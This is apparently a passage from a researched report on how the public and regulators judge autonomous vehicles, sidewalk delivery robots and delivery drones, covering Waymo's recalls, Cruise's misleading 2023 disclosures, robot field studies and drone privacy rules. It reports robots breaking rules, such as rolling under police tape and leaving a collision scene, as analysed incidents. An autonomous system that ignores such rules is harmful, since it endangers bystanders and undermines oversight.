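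Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026, some of its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The company paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled over 3,800 vehicles in June (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

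The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving Waymo's cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo in San Francisco went briefly onto the shoulder as it tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, before the police blocked its way. A driver's video of this spread widely.

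California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The restriction covered commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV made the decision public on 17 November. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, though it kept testing there with trained staff behind the wheel.

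A DMV spokesman said the cars kept entering active construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Road workers are bystanders with unusually little protection, because they are on foot beside fast traffic, often with their backs to it, and rely on drivers to respect the closure. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

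Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, bringing the total to four in under a year for passing school buses, entering closed lanes or misreading police. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. One recall covers closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other covers police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer's signals until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

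Nobody reported an injury or a collision from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not add to Waymo's count of injury crashes even if that comparison covered freeways.

### From a sighting to a sanction

Until July 2026, police throughout California, like the San Bruno officers, could stop a driverless car but could not cite it for a moving violation, because the citation had to go to a driver. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure that began on 1 July.

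An officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. If the officer has stopped the car, they may tell its remote operator that a notice is coming. They leave the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, they send it to an address the company has given emergency services.

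The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. An officer who reasonably believes that the driving endangered others can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

This penalty is for failing to pass on the notice. The DMV's memo sets no fine for the violation itself and no number of notices at which a company would lose its permit. The notice gives the DMV, which controls the permit, a record of what an officer observed. The DMV can then act on a pattern, as it did over freeways, though it is unclear whether any notices contributed to that decision. There seems to be no published count of the notices police have issued since July, so outsiders cannot yet tell how often officers use them or whether violations are becoming less common.

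Bystanders cannot issue notices, so someone who sees a robotaxi run a red light has to interest an officer, a journalist or an agency. Good records helped in the school-bus case. Buses in Austin carry cameras that film any vehicle passing an extended stop arm, so the school district could give regulators dates, places and video. A pedestrian who has an unsettling encounter with a robotaxi has no comparable evidence, and many violations probably go unrecorded for that reason.

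The speed of enforcement also depends on which authority acts. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving five days after the incident with the Highway Patrol, because the company needs the state's permission to operate. The federal regulator, NHTSA, works through defects and recalls. It opened its first school bus investigation about three weeks after the earliest known case, and more than a year after that case it was still trying to determine whether the fix worked.

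### What Cruise left out

California's new procedure relies on companies to hand over evidence against themselves. Such self-reporting failed badly in 2023 at Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and, as programmed, began to pull the car over out of traffic. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped again.

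Pulling over did so much harm because the car had not detected where the woman was. It is normally good practice after a crash, and from a distance the car could have appeared to be carefully clearing the road.

In its public statement, Cruise stressed that the car had braked hard to reduce the impact but did not mention the dragging. The company met DMV officials the next day and played them a video, which the DMV later said ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the whole recording but had connection problems. They had also chosen to rely on the video instead of telling officials about the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about.

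The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. It later admitted in a federal criminal case to filing a false report. Its owner, General Motors, abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024.

If Cruise had described the whole event on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended it, because dragging an injured person is a serious failure. But officials could then have treated it as a software fault that might be fixed. Because they learned the full story from someone else, they also had to doubt what Cruise had told them about everything they could not observe. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, Cruise had failed in integrity as well as ability.

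San Franciscans were in a worse position than the DMV to judge Cruise. They had seen its cars block fire engines and stall at junctions, but watching the cars stop at crossings could not show them what the cars detected underneath them or what the company was telling its regulator.

Waymo has been more forthcoming. It publishes its mileage, and its recall notice describes the school-bus fault in some detail, including the first case, which its own staff found. But the public still gets much of its information from the company. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's summary of the new query marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

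### Minor offences or early warnings

The crash record supports a relaxed view of the violations. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same miles, including 87 more that injured a pedestrian. When its cars were driving four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented a crash with serious injuries about every eight days. The school-bus and closed-lane incidents hurt nobody, and people break these rules too, including five around a single bus in Austin. Restrictions could lead to more injuries if they push riders back into ordinary taxis, and most of the people hurt would not know that a robotaxi might have prevented their injuries.

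The violations can still be regarded as warnings, because crashes are rare and a new fault can persist for a long time before it shows up in the statistics. The software that made cars drive past school buses was in wide use for about eight weeks. At two million miles a week, the cars would have covered around 16 million miles and, at Waymo's average rate, had about 11 injury crashes. One or two more would have looked like chance, even if the victims were children getting off a bus. The 12 citations, the television video and Waymo's own monitoring all pointed to the fault before it injured anyone.

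Crash statistics also average over many software versions and kinds of road. When California took Waymo off its freeways, the latest published figures ended in June and compared the cars with human driving on surface streets, so they could not have included the autumn's incidents. The DMV's description of Waymo's freeway driving as an "imminent hazard" therefore doesn't contradict the company's claim to be much safer than human drivers. It seems sensible that the agency left the cars on city streets, where the evidence for them is strong, and removed them from freeways, where they kept repeating a dangerous mistake.

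The absence of injuries is less reassuring for some violations than for others. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed may miss the workers because it detects and avoids them, or because they happen to be elsewhere. Waymo said in its recall notice that its cars could still detect people and avoid collisions as they passed the school buses. This is a fair defence, and that ability probably made the violations less dangerous than if a distracted driver had committed them. But the stopping rule exists so that children's safety does not depend on each driver spotting each child in time. Waymo's cars also do not avoid every collision. NHTSA is investigating one that hit and injured a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026.

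How much a single violation should change someone's mind about a robotaxi's safety depends on how often safe and unsafe cars would each commit it. A parking ticket is weak evidence. An illegal U-turn is stronger evidence, particularly if nobody can say whether the software was supposed to allow it. The repeated entries into closed lanes are the strongest evidence, because Waymo had already recalled its cars for the same kind of error and believed them ready to return.

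An outsider judging Waymo's record with school buses would want to know how many stopped buses its cars have met, how often the cars failed to wait, and how often human drivers fail to wait in the same places. Waymo's safety board looked at the rates for human drivers before it decided on the December recall, but the recall notice does not give those rates or the number of times Waymo's cars stopped for a bus and stayed stopped.

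## Sidewalk robots: what field studies observed

When a robotaxi reaches a red light, everyone nearby knows what the law requires. Sidewalks have few written rules about who steps aside, so people judge a delivery robot mostly by behavior such as waiting for them and leaving room to pass. Pennsylvania law defines delivery robots as pedestrians (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023, *Sharing the Sidewalk*), but that doesn't settle who moves when a robot and a person meet on a narrow sidewalk.

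### Who gives way

Cheon and Shin (2025), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, describe walking alongside delivery robots in Seoul for a week each in a crowded central district and a quieter area of offices and new housing. Robots had worked at both sites for over a year, so most of the novelty had gone. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside for anyone. If a person was in the way, the robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice asking to pass, but it stayed silent when the obstacle was a dog, a box or another robot. Cheon and Shin call these findings partial because their paper is mainly about the research method.

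Pelikan and colleagues filmed about 12 hours of Starship deliveries in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. Most people paid the robots little attention, and people made room for them so smoothly that it was easy to miss. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost to let a robot through. Another turned sideways and lifted a bag. A restaurant worker putting traffic cones around an open basement door pulled a trolley in, then pulled the trolley in further after seeing the robot hesitate. A window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside, but the robot slowed down where a person would have hurried through, so the cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a small kick.

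Pelikan and colleagues say that people "grant passage" to the robots. They picked clips that show how this happens, so their study doesn't measure how often it does. In 2021, students watched robots made by Kiwibot for 12 hours in downtown San José, California, and in a shopping mall there. Alexander (2022) reports in *Robots Among Us* that the robots often stopped and then started again, seemingly at random. People hesitated, then walked around them or changed direction. Robots went around people far less often.

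The best counts come from Northern Arizona University, where Starship robots share paths with students. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, reviewed 187 hours of video from ten places on campus. When a robot's path crossed a person's, they timed the gap between the first leaving the crossing point and the second reaching it. They classed a gap of 1.5 seconds or less as a dangerous conflict, up to three seconds as a moderate conflict, and up to five seconds as a normal encounter.

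Of 192 encounters with pedestrians or cyclists, 40 were dangerous and 66 moderate. In 12 of the dangerous encounters, the gap between the robot and the person was zero, meaning that either they collided or part of the person's body was above the robot as they passed. The table shows what the pedestrians did.

| Pedestrian's reaction | Robot reached the crossing point first | Pedestrian reached it first |
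|---|---|---|
| Swerved | 51 | 54 |
| Slowed or stopped | 6 | 0 |
| Sped up | 0 | 2 |
| Did nothing | 38 | 18 |
| Total | 95 | 74 |

Pedestrians took evasive action in 113 of 169 encounters (67%). Even when they reached the crossing point first, they swerved almost three-quarters of the time. The study's totals imply that robots stopped in roughly half the cases where they arrived second. But a robot that stops to give way is still in the path, so the pedestrian has to walk around it.

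These figures cover only close encounters. Gehrke and colleagues left out any with a gap of more than five seconds and any that a person started on purpose. They also point out that someone who is relaxed about robots may choose to pass close to one, which would count as a conflict even if nobody was in danger.

Other evidence is much thinner. *Navigating Shared Space* (Marohn, 2025) reports on 25 encounters in West Hollywood, and gives the share of pedestrians who carried on without significant adjustment as 36% in one passage and 64% in another.

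### Why a smooth encounter proves little

A collision usually happens only when the robot fails to give way and the person fails to dodge. Suppose a robot fails in one encounter in five, a pedestrian fails in one in a hundred, and the two are independent. They will collide, on average, once in 500 encounters. If a bad software update doubles the robot's failure rate, they will collide once in 250. Someone who watched 50 encounters before the update and 50 after would most likely see no collisions, and could easily conclude that the robot gave way just as often after the update.

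Trust based on the absence of collisions would therefore fail Jacovi and colleagues' test, since the robot could get much worse without the trust changing. Researchers in Delft, the Netherlands, came close to testing this when they put a remotely controlled robot on the pavement and, in some trials, had it deliberately ignore people. According to Weinberg and colleagues' summary, this was likely to cause conflict, and people had to move out of the robot's way, but they were fairly adaptable. It would be better to watch who changes course and how early. An observer who counted swerves would have a good chance of noticing the bad update.

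Similar problems occur indoors. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed cleaning robots in a European airport for six hours. They discuss robots that can avoid collisions but can't fit smoothly into a public space. Sometimes a robot stops suddenly, people nearby stop too, and nobody knows who should go next.

Stopping can also be a hazard. In one of the British clips, a robot braked hard as it drove over markings on the ground, though nothing visible was in its way, and the pedestrian behind it almost tripped. The robot may have been following a cautious rule about possible obstacles, but people who walk closely behind one another rely on an informal norm against stopping suddenly for no reason.

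In Pittsburgh in 2021, Weinberg and colleagues watched Kiwibot's delivery robots for 25 hours over 16 sessions and interviewed eight passers-by. They saw no collisions or near misses, which they attributed to quiet routes and to the robots stopping and waiting when someone came close. The pilot was small, with at most three robots running at once, and none went out in heavy rain or snow. Customers placed only nine orders. The company simulated another 1,400 so that more people would encounter the robots, but passers-by had no way of knowing that most of the robots were empty.

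Records for the whole six-month pilot list 17 incidents, including one collision with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. The records don't explain how the second collision happened, but a seated person can't easily step aside.

### Rescues, and a robot at a police line

Bystanders also get the robots moving again. Sidewalk robots, like pedestrians, have trouble with broken pavement and speeding drivers, according to Streetsblog SF's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* (2022). In nine hours of observation in San José, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times. Bystanders helped every time, and construction workers went out of their way to free one from wires on an active building site. In Britain, a passer-by stopped to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a waiting robot.

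People in Pittsburgh who helped robots often seemed to enjoy doing so. One woman lifted a robot out of a rut, patted it and walked off smiling. Another nudged one out of a grate with her foot after its screen displayed "HELP ME", then photographed it when a thank-you message appeared. Others walked past, or took a picture and left the robot where it was. Weinberg and colleagues ask whether it is manipulative for a robot to act distressed. They also mention online complaints from people in Estonia that passers-by who dug robots out of the snow were working for the delivery company for free. People who arrive just after a rescue see a robot that seems to manage without help.

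People can also help a robot proceed where a rule would otherwise stop it. One day in Pittsburgh, a vacuum tube lay across the sidewalk between a shop and a van. A robot came up to it, turned around, came back and turned around again. A construction worker who saw a robot approaching lifted the tube, and the robot drove underneath.

In September 2022, a video from Los Angeles showed a Serve Robotics delivery robot doing much the same at a crime scene. A bystander lifted the police tape, and the robot rolled under it and on through the scene. Lifting a strip of tape clears the way just as lifting a tube does, but a person would know that the tape still meant "keep out", whoever was holding it up, and would probably look for a police officer before going further. The video alone cannot show whether the software failed to recognise the tape or a remote worker decided to carry on. Either way,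 the incident gave bystanders unusually good evidence of how the robot treats rules, because the rule was obvious and they could see the robot break it.

The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center described a more serious case in Jersey City. After a collision that injured a cyclist, a robot run by Avride appeared to leave the scene immediately, until a bystander stopped it. It may have just resumed its route. People expect anyone involved in a crash to stay, and a robot that handles ordinary encounters well might still have no suitable response to a crash. Few passers-by would find this out, because few will see a robot hit someone.

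### Giving way without approving

Pelikan and colleagues warn that accommodating the robots does not imply accepting them, though an operator could easily mistake this cooperation for public support. People can step around a robot, as they do bins and scaffolding, without having any view on whether it should be there.

In Gehrke and colleagues' campus survey of 522 people, most of them students, 71% had changed their path because of a robot. Of those, 57% were comfortable sharing paths with robots as pedestrians, compared with 73% of the others. So most people who had given way didn't seem to mind much. The survey can't show that dodging robots made people less comfortable, because those who already disliked the robots may have kept further away from them or remembered the encounters better.

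Cyclists were less comfortable with the robots. Of the 268 people who answered as cyclists, 28% were comfortable and 32% uncomfortable. The survey probably overstates acceptance of the robots, because the researchers recruited people in the two student unions where the deliveries start, and three-quarters of the respondents had ordered from a robot.

In San José, more than 80% of the 82 people surveyed felt safe or very safe around delivery robots, but many had never seen one in person. In *Encountering Automated Delivery Robots in Public Spaces*, Duboz, Mattas and colleagues (2025) studied people who were not customers. They surveyed and observed pedestrians in one study, and used satellite positioning to track cyclists and the robot in another. Both groups were positive about sharing space with the robots, but there were practical difficulties. Crowds made it harder for the robots to find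 a way through, and cyclists' experience depended on the robot's speed and the width of the cycle lane.

Attitudes can also change within an hour. Office workers in Seoul heading out to lunch called the robots a nuisance, while workers on their way back patted them and said, "Oh, it's here again!" The robots stopped and honked in the lunchtime crowd but moved smoothly when the streets were quiet. A company would get kinder answers by surveying people at two in the afternoon than at noon. Couriers and others who worked on the street all day mostly weren't bothered.

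A few people are openly hostile. The Pittsburgh records include seven people who kicked a robot and three who flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. Kicks can be hard to interpret, though. The British window cleaner's kick would probably count as abuse in an incident log, but the video shows it came at the end of a patient attempt to let the robot pass.

### Disabled pedestrians

The robots benefit from people's cooperation only when people are able to cooperate. People usually make room by stepping off the kerb, turning sideways or squeezing past a lamppost, and someone in a wheelchair often can't do any of these. In the calculation above, a pedestrian failed to dodge once in a hundred encounters. For someone who failed half the time, the same robot would cause a collision in one encounter in ten. The robot's overall record could still look excellent, because such pedestrians might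 be a tiny share of the people on the street.

There is little field evidence on how disabled people experience sidewalk robots. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw disabled people near the robots and did no research directly with disabled people, which they say future pilots should do. They did interview one woman in a wheelchair who had met a robot halfway across a pedestrian crossing. She liked its face and rated it five out of five for safety because it stops when something is in its way and "won't move again until the other thing has moved".

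Her description is accurate, as far as the researchers could tell. The rule is reassuring on an open crossing, but it could trap her at a kerb ramp. If a robot stopped on the ramp as she came towards it from the road, it would wait for her to move, and she couldn't leave the road until the robot moved. A person who could walk would step up onto the kerb beside the ramp, and the robot would carry on. Weinberg and colleagues note that a robot blocked a kerb ramp during an earlier pilot in Pittsburgh, although they don't say why it stopped there.

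How long a blockage lasts also matters. At public meetings, members of Pittsburgh's disability task force objected to a rule that gave companies up to an hour to move an electric scooter that was blocking the sidewalk. People who can't get around the scooter may have to abandon their trip, rather than being merely inconvenienced. The same limit for broken-down robots would cause the same problem. Blocked access was also the main safety worry among the people Alexander's students interviewed in San José, although none of them mentioned seeing or hearing of a robot blocking the way.

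Blind pedestrians have a different problem, because most of the robots' signals are visual. Kiwibot's robot has a tall flag and a screen that shows eyes and short messages, and Starship's has lights and a flag. Sighted people rely mostly on the robot's movement, which blind people can't see either. A robot that stops silently in front of a blind person is an unexpected obstacle. The person may find it with a cane, but can't tell that way whether it is about to move.

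A robot's sounds can help people nearby, depending on their timing and meaning. Starship's robots chirp when they are close to someone. Gehrke and colleagues worry that the chirp may come too late for people who move faster than walking pace, including some wheelchair users. The recorded voice in Seoul is clearer because it explains what the machine is and asks people to get out of the way. But it doesn't say which way to go, and a blind person may not know where the free space is. A deaf person would miss both sounds, though they could see the robot.

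None of these field studies tested what blind people notice, so much of this is inferred from how the robots work. Cheon and Shin found that tactile paving, the raised surface that guides blind people, noticeably affected how the robots moved. If it makes them slow down or stop, they may do so where a blind person is walking, a possibility that deserves a proper test. Pet dogs in Pittsburgh barked at the robots or refused to go near them. One woman stepped into the road to keep her two dogs away from a robot, and a cyclist had to swerve around her. Guide dogs have far more training and may well ignore the robots, but it would be better to test this before a fleet arrives.

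### Permits and who can withdraw them

Disputes over sidewalk robots are partly about this access. Toronto's council banned them from sidewalks in 2021 after disability advocates objected. Other cities have allowed them under conditions, some of which residents cannot check by watching the robots. San José, for example, barred the robots in its pilot from recording anything, but interviewees worried about the cameras anyway, probably because they hadn't heard of the rule.

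Stockholm is still working out its rules for delivery robots while a fleet is already running. Foodora, a delivery company, has used Starship robots to deliver groceries in Södermalm, Solna and Sundbyberg since spring 2025, according to VTI (2026), Sweden's transport research institute. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, describe a two-year study of the deployment, the first in Sweden without staff walking beside the robots. The national transport agency decides whether a trial is safe for traffic, and the city issues its own permit for local streets.

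Existing legal categories don't fit the robots well. Sweden classes them as motorised equipment, so if Stockholm used that category to ban them from very narrow streets, it would also ban motorbikes there. Liability is also unclear if an illegally placed shop sign leads to a collision. Starship and both authorities are partners in the research, which gives the researchers good access. But it may also make people careful about what they say, because the company needs the authorities' permission to operate.

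The Stockholm researchers warn that local politicians or vocal residents could end a trial early even if the technology worked. They suggest that acceptance may depend on the robots being unobtrusive, predictable and clearly valuable to the community. A resident who never has to step aside for a robot may still ask why it should use the pavement at all, particularly if it replaces a bicycle courier and takes no cars off the road.

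Residents elsewhere may have less influence. Uber Eats began using delivery robots in central Philadelphia in March 2026, and Temple Now (2026) reported mixed reactions. State law can sometimes override local rules on sidewalk robots, and Pennsylvania has legalised them. If a city can't remove the robots, its residents may put up with them mainly because complaining seems pointless. They would still step aside on the street, as people do in Stockholm.

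## Delivery drones: when the main concerns cannot be seen

Someone sitting in the garden can't avoid a delivery drone's noise the way a pedestrian can step around a delivery robot. They also can't check most of what might worry them about the drone, such as its height, its route and the use of its cameras. A person at a crossing can see a car obey the rule to stop, but a neighbour looking up can confirm almost none of the rules a drone is meant to follow. Even so, most people who answered a survey in one Virginia town liked delivery drones, which suggests that people can accept autonomous machines without seeing them follow rules. In Dublin, however, local opposition helped to ground the drones.

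### What neighbours can hear and see

Amazon flies drones from a distribution centre in Richardson, Texas. One resident counted 52 over her home in one day, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's delivery drones are annoying an entire Texas neighborhood* (2026). Amazon told residents that its outbound drones generally fly about 225 feet above the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, lets them fly up to 400 feet.

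Residents complain about low flying, as Rowe (2026) reported in *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones*. But the 400-foot rule sets a maximum height, so a drone at 225 feet obeys it. If sound spreads evenly, that drone is about 5 decibels louder to someone directly below than it would be at 400 feet. Neighbours would struggle to tell the two heights apart by eye, because a small drone nearby can look the same size as a larger one further up.

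Amazon compares the sound to a window fan on a low setting and says that a drone making a delivery is quieter than a passing car. This may be true and still be consistent with the residents' complaints. *Land Use Guidelines for Drone Hubs in the U.S* (Ison, 2025) cites studies in which people found drones more annoying than other transport at the same decibel level, partly because the noise has a distinct pitch and comes and goes. The Straits Times' *It's raining boxes* (2026) compares an approaching drone to a mosquito in a dark bedroom, which is also annoying without being loud. Some residents also say that the number of flights bothers them more than the sound of any one drone.

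Amazon also says that fewer than 1% of the inquiries it received this year were about noise. That figure is hard to interpret, because many of the inquiries may be from customers asking about their orders, and neighbours who never order anything may complain to the city or a journalist instead.

People don't always know whose drones they are hearing. In November 2026 a resident of Spring, near Houston, told the news site Chron that about a dozen a day flew over her home. Chron identified them as Amazon's without explaining how. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Blamed for Drone Noise in Spring* (2026), the only Houston-area site on Amazon's public list was about 30 miles away, and Amazon's drones deliver within 7.5 miles. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, had been flying Walmart orders since July from a store about 5 miles away.

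The drones could still have been Amazon's. An FAA environmental decision also covers an Amazon hub less than 7 miles from the neighbourhood, although DroneXL found no sign that the hub was operating. The decision allows up to 1,000 flights a day from each of six Houston-area hubs, between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. If neighbours can't tell two companies' drones apart, they may blame a careful operator for what a careless one does.

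### A town that had lived with drones

Virginia Tech's survey of Christiansburg, a town of about 22,000 people, was the first in a community that already had residential drone delivery. Wing had been flying there for just over a year when the survey took place in November 2020. Of the 821 respondents, 87% liked the idea of drone delivery and 7% disliked it. Asked an open question about its drawbacks, 17% mentioned noise, the most common answer. Most of these people still felt positive about drone delivery, and 61% of them said they were likely to use it. Only about 4% of the sample both mentioned noise and did not feel positive.

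In a national survey the year before, 71% of respondents had been concerned about privacy and 68% about safety. The Virginia Tech researchers suggested in Issues in Science and Technology that exposure changes which drawbacks people think about. Once drones are flying, people experience the noise and convenience directly and think less about more abstract risks, much as most drivers don't worry about crashes.

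After a year of flights, a neighbour knows no more about a drone's cameras, or how Wing handles the images, than on the first day. If people in Christiansburg became less worried about privacy, they may have stopped thinking about the risk, which is closer to what Luhmann calls confidence than to trust.

The comparison with the national survey probably exaggerates the change. Many earlier surveys asked directly about privacy and other risks, which can prompt people to worry about them. People in Christiansburg had to think of the drawbacks themselves. A comparison within the town is more useful. People who had seen or heard a drone were more likely to mention noise than those who hadn't, but this doesn't show that they cared less about privacy.

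The 87% may also overstate the town's approval. Virginia Tech's *Perspectives on drone delivery* reports that researchers wrote twice to 13,774 households, advertised on Facebook and offered entry into a gift card draw. They received 834 responses, so at most about 6% of the households replied to the letters. About 62% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 33% of the US population. Many residents also have ties to Virginia Tech, which was Wing's partner in the trial and had spent months introducing the service to the town.

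The service was also small. Wing's orders in 2020 averaged 57 a week for the whole town, though they reached 97 on the busiest day. The resident in Richardson counted almost as many drones over her home in one day as Christiansburg had orders in an average week. Even if each order is counted as two flights, one out and one back, the reaction in Christiansburg is weak evidence of how people would react to a service as busy as Richardson's.

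Exposure to Wing's drones has also had the opposite effect. Wing's first trial in a residential suburb was in Bonython, Canberra, from July 2018 to February 2019. Resistance to the company's Australian trials was most sustained there, according to Zenz and Powles (2024) in *Resisting technological inevitability*.

### Privacy concerns before the drones arrive

People who have not lived with delivery drones tend to rank privacy higher among their concerns than people who have. In a June 2024 poll of 1,031 US adults, 66% did not want delivery companies taking videos or images of their homes (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, *Americans are worried about unregulated drone delivery services*, 2024).

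The wording probably raised that figure. Before answering, respondents read that drones look at people's homes and yards, and that some people worry companies will keep the images, while others trust them not to. The only two answer options did not distinguish between using a camera to find the doorstep and storing the footage. The Vanderbilt group also campaigns for regulation of drone delivery. Still, the poll shows that many people object once told about the cameras, which they might not otherwise have considered.

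In *Not in My Backyard?*, Guazzo, Rosati and Lynn (2026) studied 764 US citizens as bystanders to drone delivery, using structural equation modelling, which estimates how several attitudes relate to one another at once. People who found drones more intrusive had stronger privacy concerns, and those with stronger privacy concerns were less accepting of drone delivery, both in general and near their homes. People who saw more benefits were much more accepting in general, but perceived benefits did not overcome resistance to drones nearby.

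Survey answers like these can't establish which attitude came first, because people who already dislike drones may find them more intrusive for that reason. But the distinction between general and local acceptance helps interpret the Christiansburg result, since the 87% who liked "the idea of drone delivery" did not necessarily want drones over their own roofs.

*Delivery Drone Dilemmas* compares the public with professionals in government, consultancy, industry and other fields. Marsden, Campbell and Smith (2026) recruited 53 professionals and 610 residents of Coventry, Cornwall and the Bournemouth area. Each person sorted statements on a grid from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. The grid had few places at either end, so people had to choose what mattered most to them. The researchers then grouped people who sorted the statements in similar ways.

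The largest group of residents in all three places, whom the researchers called Drone Sceptics, worried about privacy, terrorism and environmental harm. It contained 262 people, or 43% of the residents. Another third did not fit clearly into any group. The table compares the sceptics in Coventry with the professionals. A positive score means people placed the statement towards the "agree" end, and a negative score means the opposite.

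| Statement | Coventry sceptics | Professionals who advocated drones | Other four professional groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone cameras are not a significant privacy issue | −1.74 | −0.08 | −1.70 to −0.98 |
| People have a right to limit drone flights over their house | 1.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 to 1.02 |
| The public cannot understand how delivery drones will affect them | −0.28 | 1.73 | −1.56 to 0.04 |
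| Emergency services' drones should be treated differently from retailers' | 1.40 | 2.01 | 0.84 to 1.59 |

All the groups of professionals except the advocates shared the sceptics' concern about cameras, though the scores are only roughly comparable because the professionals sorted 40 statements and the residents 25. The advocates were also the only group to agree strongly that the public could not understand how drones would affect them. Marsden and colleagues warn that ignoring the gap between advocates and the public could cause problems when services begin.

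Only seven people in Coventry were in a group particularly concerned about noise and tranquillity, and the other two places had no such group. Coventry and part of Cornwall had drone trials, but few residents had delivery drones regularly flying overhead. Repeating the exercise in Richardson would be interesting because noise would presumably matter much more there.

Noise ranked sixth of 12 concerns about drones in Helsinki in autumn 2025, according to State Aviation Journal's *Drone Survey Results*. Criminal activity, invasion of privacy and misuse of data were among the biggest worries, and 27.3% of respondents were very worried about crime. The survey was one of a series that drew more than 8,000 responses in Helsinki, Hamburg, Stockholm, Gdansk, Riga and Tartu. Across the six cities, people who knew more about drones trusted and accepted them more, but, as with driverless cars, they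 may have learned more because they already liked the technology.

### What a drone's identification signal leaves out

US rules require most drones to broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, which the FAA compares to a digital license plate. The signal gives an identifying number, the drone's position, height and speed, the location of its control station, the time, and whether there is an emergency. Anyone within range can receive it with a suitable phone app. Only the FAA can match the number to a registered owner, and it shares that information with police and other authorised agencies but not with neighbours.

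The signal can still help a neighbour identify a drone's operator. If the identifying number is a serial number, it starts with a code for the manufacturer. Amazon and Wing design their own drones, so someone in Spring with the right app might have been able to tell which company's drones were flying overhead.

A neighbour would find it hard to check a drone's height from the signal, which gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface. They would have to subtract the height of the ground before comparing the result with the 400-foot limit. To check the route, they would need to know where the drone was supposed to go, which the signal leaves out.

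Remote ID also contains no information about what the cameras record, who sees the images or how long the company keeps them. A drone that stored pictures of every garden on its route would broadcast the same signal as one that stored none. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, the signal can support warranted trust about where a drone is, but any trust it creates about privacy is unwarranted.

The signal also creates a privacy problem. *Drone delivery and the value of customer privacy* points out that someone could use the broadcast location to follow a drone from a shop to a house and link the customer to the purchase. A neighbour could therefore find out which shop a customer used more easily than whether the drone had filmed the neighbour's garden. Combining several orders on one trip would make it harder to link customers to purchases, but might mean longer waits or higher fees.

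Designers could also put information on the drone. *Unpacking the message* (Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2026) argues that bystanders need clear signs of a drone's intentions because, unlike the customer, they have no prior information about it. A light could show that the drone was about to descend. Bystanders could check that signal by watching the drone, but they could not check a light meant to show that the cameras were off.

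None of the operators discussed here seems to have given neighbours a way to check how it handles images. A company could let residents request any pictures of their homes, but residents would have to trust the company to hand over everything. An independent auditor with access to the stored data would provide better evidence. So would cameras too coarse to show a face, if someone outside the company had tested them. In both cases, neighbours would rely on the auditor or tester instead of on anything they had seen.

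### Flights beyond the operator's sight

The FAA's basic rules for commercial drones require the operator to keep the drone in sight. This is impractical for home delivery, so delivery companies need separate permission. In April 2019, Wing became the first drone company to receive an FAA air carrier certificate, six months before it started deliveries in Christiansburg.

The FAA wants a standard set of rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It published a proposal on 7 August 2025, almost a year after its deadline, and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the rule since July and still had it on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

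One disputed part of the proposal would sometimes require the pilot of a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to yield to a delivery drone. The exceptions include aircraft landing at or leaving airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. Pilots may find it hard to yield to a small drone they can't see, so the rule could be difficult to follow, and it could also be difficult to see whether pilots are following it. The FAA reopened public comments on the issue in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

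### Services stopped or moved

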